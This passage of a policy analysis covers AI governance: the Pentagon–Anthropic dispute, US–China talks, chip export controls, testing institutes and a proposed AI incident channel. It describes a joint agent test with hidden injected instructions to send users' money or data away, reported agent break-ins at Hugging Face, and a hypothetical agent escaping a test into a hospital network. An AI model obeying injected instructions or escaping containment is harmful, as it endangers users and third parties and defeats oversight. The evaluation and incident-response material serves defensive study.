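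Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention. One precedent is the 1997 landmine treaty, which its supporters negotiated separately after the convention produced only restrictions. The treaty banned landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence what many countries buy and sell, but it would do little to slow competition between the largest military powers unless they later joined.

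### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The strongest recent attempt to limit American military use of AI came from a supplier, Anthropic. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and gave Anthropic a $200 million contract that July. In September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

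On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The company challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

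| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Accepted | Rejected |

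The Pentagon's central argument was that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will do any lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, cites evidence in the court record that Claude had refused some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Another argument, based on democratic accountability, is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

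Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. It also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking about AI safety. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco agreed, finding that officials wanted to "make a public example" of the company and had no real reason to think it would sabotage its model.

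The majority in Washington did not need to find bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

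The reliability argument is a good reason to buy another model, and the Pentagon had given similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. The argument is a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk, because a commander can plan around a limit he has read in the contract. The unexpected refusals were a more serious problem for him than the two stated limits, but needing a different model for those tasks would not require the Pentagon to stop every contractor from using Claude in its Pentagon work.

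The dispute was also more about who sets the limit than what the limit should be. Directive 3000.09 already requires human judgement and testing, so the Pentagon could have said it had no wish to use Claude as Anthropic feared. But a promise of "all lawful uses" leaves the department free to change its own policy, whereas changing a contract clause would have required Anthropic's consent. Congress could set a firmer limit in law, which would also answer the objection that a private company should not decide.

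On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor, and that the Pentagon had not given the required notice. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to deny the request. Whatever the court decides, other developers have seen that refusing the Pentagon a use of its models can harm a company.

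### Nuclear weapons in 2024, military decisions in 2026

The presidents of the United States and China have twice agreed that people should keep a role in military decisions. At a summit in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in AI's military decisions.

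| | Peru, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | In both governments' published accounts | In no written statement |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major military actions" |
| Human role | Control | Involvement |
| Chinese account | Same commitment | AI should remain "under human control", with no mention of military decisions |
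| Means of checking | None | None announced |

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent using both phrases about scope in one sentence. The phrases differ greatly, because an army makes thousands of decisions a day and very few of them are major. The Chinese wording, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* takes from the state news agency Xinhua, is broad enough to cover chatbots.

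The 2024 statement is narrower but more useful as a rule, because few people can order a nuclear strike, everyone knows what one is, and "control" requires more than "involvement". Both governments gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither was known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear strike. The statement also doesn't stop a president from basing that decision on a false warning from a machine.

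The Shenzhen understanding could restrain far more if the two governments ever define it. A rule that slows an army's decisions directly affects competition, although Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Each side will therefore want to know exactly what the other has accepted. The understanding may still help officials who discuss AI in the wider dialogue between the two countries, because they can now ask for details of something both leaders are said to support.

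### One strike, four kinds of human involvement

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a standoff, and one has a system that searches drone images for mobile missile launchers. It flags 100 targets, of which 90 are launchers and 10 are civilian fuel trucks. The launchers will probably move within half an hour. The army could involve a human in any of these ways.

| What the officer does | Total officer time | Fuel trucks hit |
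|---|---|---|
| Switches the system on that morning and lets it attack | 1 minute | 10 |
| Reads a summary and approves the whole list | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Has 10 seconds to cancel each strike | 17 minutes | 9 |
| Checks each target against a second source | 10 hours | 2 |

The government could truthfully say in all four cases that a human was involved. Only the last arrangement gives the officer a good chance of finding the mistakes, and one officer would take far too long. The army would need 20 trained officers to finish the checks in half an hour. It may accept losing some launchers rather than keep so many people ready, or it may attack only the targets it has time to check. Both are choices about risk that the government would not reveal by saying only that a human was involved.

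The example also shows a gap in the 2024 statement. An attacker that uses conventional missiles has not decided to use nuclear weapons, so the statement does not apply to its strike. But if some of the targeted launchers carry nuclear missiles, the other side may believe it is about to lose them and fire those that remain. Its leaders would still control the decision to launch, but they would have only minutes to make it.

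A workable rule would name the actions it covers, including conventional attacks on nuclear forces. It would require an officer with the authority to refuse, evidence from outside the AI system involved, and a minimum time for each decision. It would also need an exception for stopping incoming missiles, with limits on where such defences may fire. The two governments could agree on all of this and still distrust each other, because neither can tell from outside whether officers have checked the other's strikes.

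## Coordinating with allies

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI programme depends on foreign companies. American companies design the best AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using Dutch and Japanese machines as well as American ones. The United States therefore asks its allies to match its export controls, so that Chinese companies cannot buy in Japan the machines they are barred from buying in the United States. It also needs allies' help with intelligence and enforcement. Singaporean authorities, for example, inspected the company Megaspeed with American agents. Allied testers can examine models in languages that few American testers speak. China will also find it harder to dismiss a demand for safety rules as American self-interest if ten governments make it together.

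In return for cooperating, allies want access to American models and chips, and a voice in the rules they have to follow. Without these, cooperating can leave them worse off. Suppose matching an American export control costs an ally's industry $3 billion a year in lost sales. Slowing the rival is worth $10 billion a year to the whole alliance, but only $1 billion of that to this ally. It will refuse unless the others offer it something worth at least $2 billion a year, or threaten it with a loss of that size. To get allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, Washington has relied more on threats than on offers.

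### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

The Dutch company ASML makes machines that use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and no other company makes them. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment to China, then asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. VOA's *Netherlands Soon to Announce Controls on IT Exports to China* (2023) quotes the Dutch economic affairs minister, Micky Adriaansens, who called the talks "intense" but said the two sides agreed on the main issues.

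| Equipment | Who required a licence, and from when |
|---|---|
| ASML's EUV machines | Netherlands, 2019 |
| 23 types of Japanese equipment | Japan, July 2023 |
| ASML's better DUV machines (NXT:2000 series) | Netherlands, September 2023 |
| Two older DUV models (1970i and 1980i) | United States, October 2023; Netherlands, September 2024 |

The allies' rules came nine to eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese factories could keep buying in the meantime. The Dutch rules also left out ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. The United States restricted those two on the grounds that they contained American parts, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments. In September 2024 the Dutch government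 took over the licensing and copied the relevant American wording, which kept the policy Washington wanted in place.

The older machines matter because they are more capable than the designers of the controls assumed. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV machines to make chips beyond the limits Washington had set. According to tportal, he also warned that the results would be worse and production would be unprofitable. A government that badly wants AI chips may accept the losses.

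A gap in allied export controls does more damage when more countries make the chipmaking machine in question. If only ASML makes it, the Dutch government decides through its export licences whether China gets it. If American and Japanese companies both make it, an American ban mostly moves the order to Japan. Suppose a Chinese factory had planned to buy 30 machines from an American supplier, and a Japanese competitor can build five extra a month. The ban delays the factory by six months at most, and the American company loses 30 sales to a competitor that can spend the money on developing better machines.

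Buyers can also stock up before a control begins. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a new sales ban would have little effect on them before 2029. A ban on servicing would work faster. More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, and without ASML's engineers the share of working chips they produce would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months.

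This is why the MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, covers repairs and software updates as well as sales. The bill would give Washington 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade its allies to adopt comparable controls, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If it failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign companies' equipment itself. The weakness of this timetable is that it would give Chinese factories up to eight months to collect spare parts and train their own repair staff.

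The Dutch government has lobbied hard against the bill. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters on 25 November 2026, during a visit to Beijing, that he was focused on making sure it did not pass. The bill's sponsors hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. ASML's finance chief estimates that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15%, or nearly €5 billion a year at 2025 sales. He also argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors. ASML has an interest in saying so, but a factory that loses its repair service does have a strong reason to find another supplier.

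Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma complains instead that Washington allows some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding more from its allies. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. An American official could answer that selling chipmaking machines gives away more, because a chip is useful for a few years while a machine can make chips for decades. That distinction is reasonable, but it permits sales by Nvidia, an American company, while forbidding sales by ASML, a Dutch one. The Netherlands is now working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and may consider countermeasures if it becomes law. If Washington closes this gap in equipment controls over their objections, these governments may be less willing to help close the next one.

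### The network of testing institutes

Allies have cooperated more easily on testing, which costs their companies nothing. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* lists the countries as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was the first chair. The members agreed to work together on research, testing and interpreting results, and to share tools so that more countries could take part.

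In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. The United States remained a member, but NIST (2026) described part of its institute's role in the network as advocating "for U.S. interests".

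The network's work has become more technical. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full ability. The members plan to work on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

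Allies need common testing methods before they can agree on common rules. If Britain and Japan test the same model and get different scores, they cannot agree on a danger threshold until they know whether their methods caused the difference. The network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, showed that small differences in method could change the results (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

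### What a joint test found

The network began its third and largest joint test in July 2025, and every member except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and one on hacking.

Singapore led the first half. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Farsi, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as applying for official documents under a false identity. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone. Two other AI models judged each attempt, and so did people who knew the language.

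The larger of the two agents passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The AI judges disagreed with human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. The AI judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on an AI judge in those languages could approve an agent that human testers would fail.

An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work its tools, so a failure was not always dangerous. The larger agent passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, but with only 156 tasks in each language, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 points. The Canadian testers observed that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but failed partway through because they handled the translated tools badly. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they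 become more capable.

Britain led the second half, in which three institutes ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking exercises. The models solved almost no extra exercises when they were allowed to process and write twice as much text. On 13% to 40% of the exercises they failed, the models had run into faults in the test computers. The exercises were still solvable, but testers who overlook such faults may conclude that a model is less dangerous than it is.

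An institute that takes part in a joint test may not be able to run one. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the records of all three joint tests and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud for the third test, but Singapore ran them. Canada is far richer than Kenya, but it has no documented run in any of the three either. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and lead part of the work. That would cost more and probably slow the tests down, but when a new model appeared, an ally that wanted its own results would not have to wait for London or Singapore.

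### Summits and the EU AI Act

Allies disagree more openly at the AI summits, where leaders are asked to sign political statements. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said that the text was too vague about global governance and did not do enough on national security.

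The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration that more than 80 countries endorsed, including the United States, Britain and China. More countries signed than in Paris, but the declaration was voluntary and general. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

The United States and the EU cannot settle their dispute over the EU's AI Act with vague wording, because the Act binds any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. American officials see the Act as Europe regulating American companies. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, though OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Europeans are divided too. Executives from dozens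 of European companies, including ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked that month for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties.

Allies should find the reporting duty the easiest part of the Act to defend, especially after the Hugging Face breach. The US government now wants prompt reports too, so the two sides could agree on a common form and deadline even if they never agree on the rest.

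### Allied responses to the June 2026 cut-off

When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the block covered countries the US shares intelligence with. Mythos 5 users in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere lost a tool they had been using to look for flaws in critical systems such as power and water.

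The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days later. President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but also "strictly nationalist", according to Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Other leaders were more careful. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that German chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington and said that Europe needed to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely.

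Macron's best argument was that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop working at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This may not have alarmed Washington much in June, because customers had few equally good models to switch to. The argument becomes stronger as open-weight models improve.

The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, keep their access to advanced models. Approving companies would take longer but make more sense, since approving all of France would also cover any Chinese-owned company there. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that the summit ended without an agreement. Allies regained access once Washington withdrew the controls, but they had no protection against another order.

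Some governments had already begun to look for alternatives to American AI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the shutdown raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). French and German intelligence agencies were turning to European companies.

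### Options for middle powers

Countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada are often called middle powers, because they have money and skilled people but cannot match the United States or China alone. Their cheapest choice is to keep relying on American models. They get the best systems without paying to develop any, but an official in Washington can switch those systems off. A hospital or power company can limit the damage from a shutoff by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own computers. Such a model would be some months behind the best, but much better than nothing. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government would have to test them carefully first.

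Building a national model removes this dependence only if the country can also get the chips. If Britain spent the whole £1.1 billion on American chips at about $45,000 each, including servers and networking, it could buy roughly 32,000. That is enough to train a useful model, but the leading American developers would still have far more, and US export rules would still apply to the chips after delivery. The money might be better spent on a few systems the country cannot do without, such as those its intelligence agencies use, than on trying to match OpenAI.

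Several countries could pool their money instead. Policy Prompt's *The Middle Powers’ Stag Hunt*, an interview with Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, is named after a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to leave and catch a rabbit alone. Babic argues that AI, unlike the space race, has no clear finish line, so it is not obvious that a country gains by refusing to cooperate.

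Cooperation can still fail if partners doubt each other. Suppose five countries each put 20 into a joint model that is worth 35 to each of them, for a gain of 15, while buying American access instead would give each a safe gain of 5. If the project needs all five, a country should join only if it sees at least a 71% chance that the other four will all stay, because 0.71 × 35 − 20 is about 5. That means being about 92% sure of each one. If the project could survive the loss of any one partner, 74% would be enough. A shared project should therefore have some spare money and no partner whose departure would end it. Governments would also have to agree in advance where the data centre goes and who may use the model in a crisis, which is when a partner would most want to keep it for itself.

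The last option is a bloc for restraint, whose members would admit only AI models that meet their safety rules. Its power would depend on the size of its market. A developer that earns 20% of its income in the bloc will accept an outside audit that costs 2% of its total income, but will probably leave if the bloc demands a year's halt that would cost 40%. A bloc could therefore secure better testing and incident reports, but it could not stop the AI race by closing its markets. It might also face American retaliation, and its own companies would lose access to any model whose developer left.

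Some middle powers can bargain on their own because they control something the great powers need. Wong points to Malaysia's growing chip industry and to countries that supply rare earths. The Netherlands has the strongest position as long as no other company can make ASML's best machines. It could offer stricter rules on servicing in exchange for Washington's written promise to give notice before cutting off access to a model and to exempt hospitals and power companies from the cutoff. The Dutch would still lose sales, but they would get something in return, which the MATCH Act does not offer.

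## Negotiating with a rival

Washington can offer its allies models and chips in return for cooperation, but it has few such incentives to offer China, because almost anything valuable in AI would help China catch up. Talks between rivals therefore have to begin with something both governments want anyway, such as a way to tell an accident from an attack.

A negotiation on AI risk has roughly five steps.

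1. Find a danger that both governments believe in and that neither can deal with alone.
2. Choose topics that both can discuss without giving away an advantage.
3. Agree on words, so that each side knows what it has promised.
4. Set up a channel, with trained people at each end.
5. Protect the channel from quarrels about other matters, because both sides will need it most when relations are bad.

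The United States and China have been trying to negotiate over AI risk since 2023. So far they have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not publicly defined what counts as an incident.

### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line. Biden and Xi authorised further talks for the following year.

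Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, since Washington had tightened its chip rules seven months earlier.

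The delegations had no shared danger to discuss. Sullivan thinks loss of control seemed abstract to Chinese officials, who were more interested in spreading AI through their economy than in building the most powerful models. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China cares so little about building them. He thinks its developers are behind because they lack computing power. If he is right, Chinese officials would have seen a proposal to restrain frontier models as a proposal to keep China behind.

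Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that November to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan then urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found little interest.

### The revival after Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, alarmed the US and Chinese governments in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this alarm prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. At that summit, the leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

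Chinese and American officials could more easily share a concern about a hacking tool than about runaway AI. Banks in both countries run much of the same software, and officials could worry about attacks on them without a theory of superintelligence. Beijing may also have had a competitive motive. Remler says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and a government whose developers despair of catching up has a reason to want limits on whoever is ahead. Beijing's fear of hacking could still be sincere, but its interest in limits might fade if Chinese developers caught up.

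Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said in May that US policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner.

The details came out of trade talks. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Xi arrived in Washington that week, and both governments announced the result after he left.

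### One agreement, two texts

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
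| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

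If Washington's planned legal definition limits "super intelligence" to the most advanced systems, Beijing might count an accident with an ordinary hospital model as an incident when Washington would not. The two governments could avoid this problem by writing a separate definition for the channel.

They also stress different dangers. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Those words fit criminals and hostile states better than an agent that escapes from a test. A month later Wang said AI should remain under human control, and Xi repeated this to Trump in November. China had already used the same phrase in its 2023 governance proposals, so these statements are weak evidence that Chinese officials have become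 more worried about loss of control since Geneva.

### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

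Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

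The leaders' own meeting may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times thought the White House was probably referring to it, but the hour they spent also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to compare testing methods. It is unclear whether officials held a separate working session in November. The channel's status is also unclear, since on 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

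Specialists had low expectations for the round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Exchanging information about recent incidents would have been a good start.

### Topics that do not leak an advantage

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger and benefit of cooperation depend on the area of research. They are responding to people in Washington who distrust any cooperation with China on AI because they think it would endanger national security. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They see promise in research on verification (ways to check compliance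 with an agreement) and shared protocols (common procedures for safety work).

The next table applies the same three questions to topics that the dialogue might cover. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Topic | Advances dangerous abilities | Reveals secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and timing of incident warnings | No | Little | Little |
| How to run and score a safety test | Little | Little, if the questions stay private | Little |
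| Tools for checking an agreement | Little | Some, if engineers try them in working data centres | Some, if one side supplies the tools |
| Test questions about biological weapons | Yes, because they point to the hard steps | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished methods for making agents reliable | Yes, because armies want reliable agents too | Yes | Little |

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could therefore be safe or reckless, depending on what testers share. An American tester can explain how many times to repeat a test, or how to tell when faulty test computers have lowered a model's score, without revealing any of the questions. But she should not hand over the list of questions that a dangerous model can answer.

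Discussing even the safest topics is useless if neither side changes anything afterward. Sharing better testing methods would help a Chinese developer notice that its model had learned to break into other computers, which would make Americans safer even if China gave nothing in return.

### What should trigger a warning

One difficulty in designing an incident channel is deciding what should trigger it. Specialists cited by VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The American proposal in September referred to national security threats.

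| What an agent does in the other country | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | National security threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads files on a small company's server | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Copies records from a government health portal | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Enters a network linked to nuclear command, without damaging it | Yes | Not yet | Yes |

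A rule based on harm would not cover the most dangerous case, an intrusion into a nuclear network that has not yet done damage. A government that finds the intruder may not wait to see whether it does any. A rule based on national security would cover that case but leave each government to decide what threatens the other.

Unauthorised access is a better trigger for warnings than harm because engineers can usually establish it from computer logs. It would produce more warnings, but probably not too many. Suppose American developers reported 400 break-ins a year and 5% of them reached China. The American office would send 20 warnings a year. If only one in 20 of those break-ins did serious harm, a rule based on harm would produce one warning a year, and staff would rarely use the channel. The two sides could still set different deadlines for different targets, such as one hour for a hospital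 or a nuclear network and three days for a small company's server.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. No government will use the channel to confess to its own attack, but a government might use it to warn of a criminal gang, especially if the gang threatens both countries.

### Who answers and what they disclose

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing testing institutes or at new regulators. The channel needs engineers on duty at all hours because a treasury secretary cannot interpret a server log. It also needs a quick route to political leaders, since engineers cannot promise that a government will not retaliate. Sisson would use that route for incidents that affect nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

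No US body is an obvious choice to receive Chinese reports. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has political weight, but Clayton runs the intelligence agencies, so Chinese officials would tell his staff as little as possible. The testing centre CAISSI would seem less threatening, but it would need more money and a legal duty to keep the reports from intelligence officers. That duty would be hard to enforce, and it would be even harder to convince Beijing that it was being followed.

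A first warning can be short. The other side needs to know when the agent got in, which addresses it used, what it was doing, whether someone has stopped it and whom to call. The warning can leave out the model's weights, training methods and test scores.

Information about software flaws is harder to share. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw, the victim needs the details to fix its systems, but could also use them to attack others. The sender could tell the software's maker first, give the victim a temporary way to block the attack, and release the details once a fix exists. Triolo says how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protected such sensitive information.

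### Why domestic reporting comes first

Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot warn anyone about an incident it does not know about. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other.

The United States has no such federal law, and the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold in California's law. China has a partial system. Since November 2025 it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. But those rules mainly concern harm to an operator's own systems, so they may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's.

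Even a strict reporting law would not help if a developer did not know what its agents were doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been in Shanghai, the US government could not have warned the Chinese government until a week after the attack ended.

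The channel should therefore also take questions from victims. A Chinese official who finds an intruder could send the American office the addresses it used and ask whether it belongs to an American developer. The office would pass the question to developers, who would have to search their records by a deadline.

### An agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American developer's test and breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. With a working channel, the next few hours might go like this.

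1. The developer's monitoring detects traffic to an outside address. Staff stop the agent and save its logs.
2. Within an hour, the developer reports the break-in to the American office.
3. An engineer there sees that the address is in China and sends a first warning, saying when the agent got in, that the developer has stopped it and that nobody ordered the attack.
4. The Chinese office confirms that it has received the warning, alerts the hospital and compares the times and addresses with the hospital's own records.
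5. The two offices exchange questions until the hospital has removed anything the agent left behind.
6. Within a few weeks, the American office reports the cause and what the developer has changed.

The Chinese engineers can check most of this, but not the claim that nobody ordered the attack. A spy agency could break into a hospital and blame a runaway AI agent. The claim is believable partly because of its timing, since spies rarely report a break-in that nobody has noticed.

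An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of an explanation matters. Suppose Chinese investigators who find an American intruder would normally think it 70% likely to be deliberate. They believe Washington would give an early warning in 80% of real accidents but in only 5% of spying operations, as a cover story. After an early warning, they should put the chance that the intrusion was deliberate at 0.7 × 0.05 divided by (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 13%. If Washington explains itself only after Beijing complains, the chance is still about 61%, because the investigators expect Washington to claim it was an accident in 90% of real accidents but also in 60% of spying operations.

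Each false claim of an accident would make the next true one less believable. A government that wanted the channel to work in a crisis would have to forbid its spies from using it as cover, and the other side would have to trust that the government had done so.

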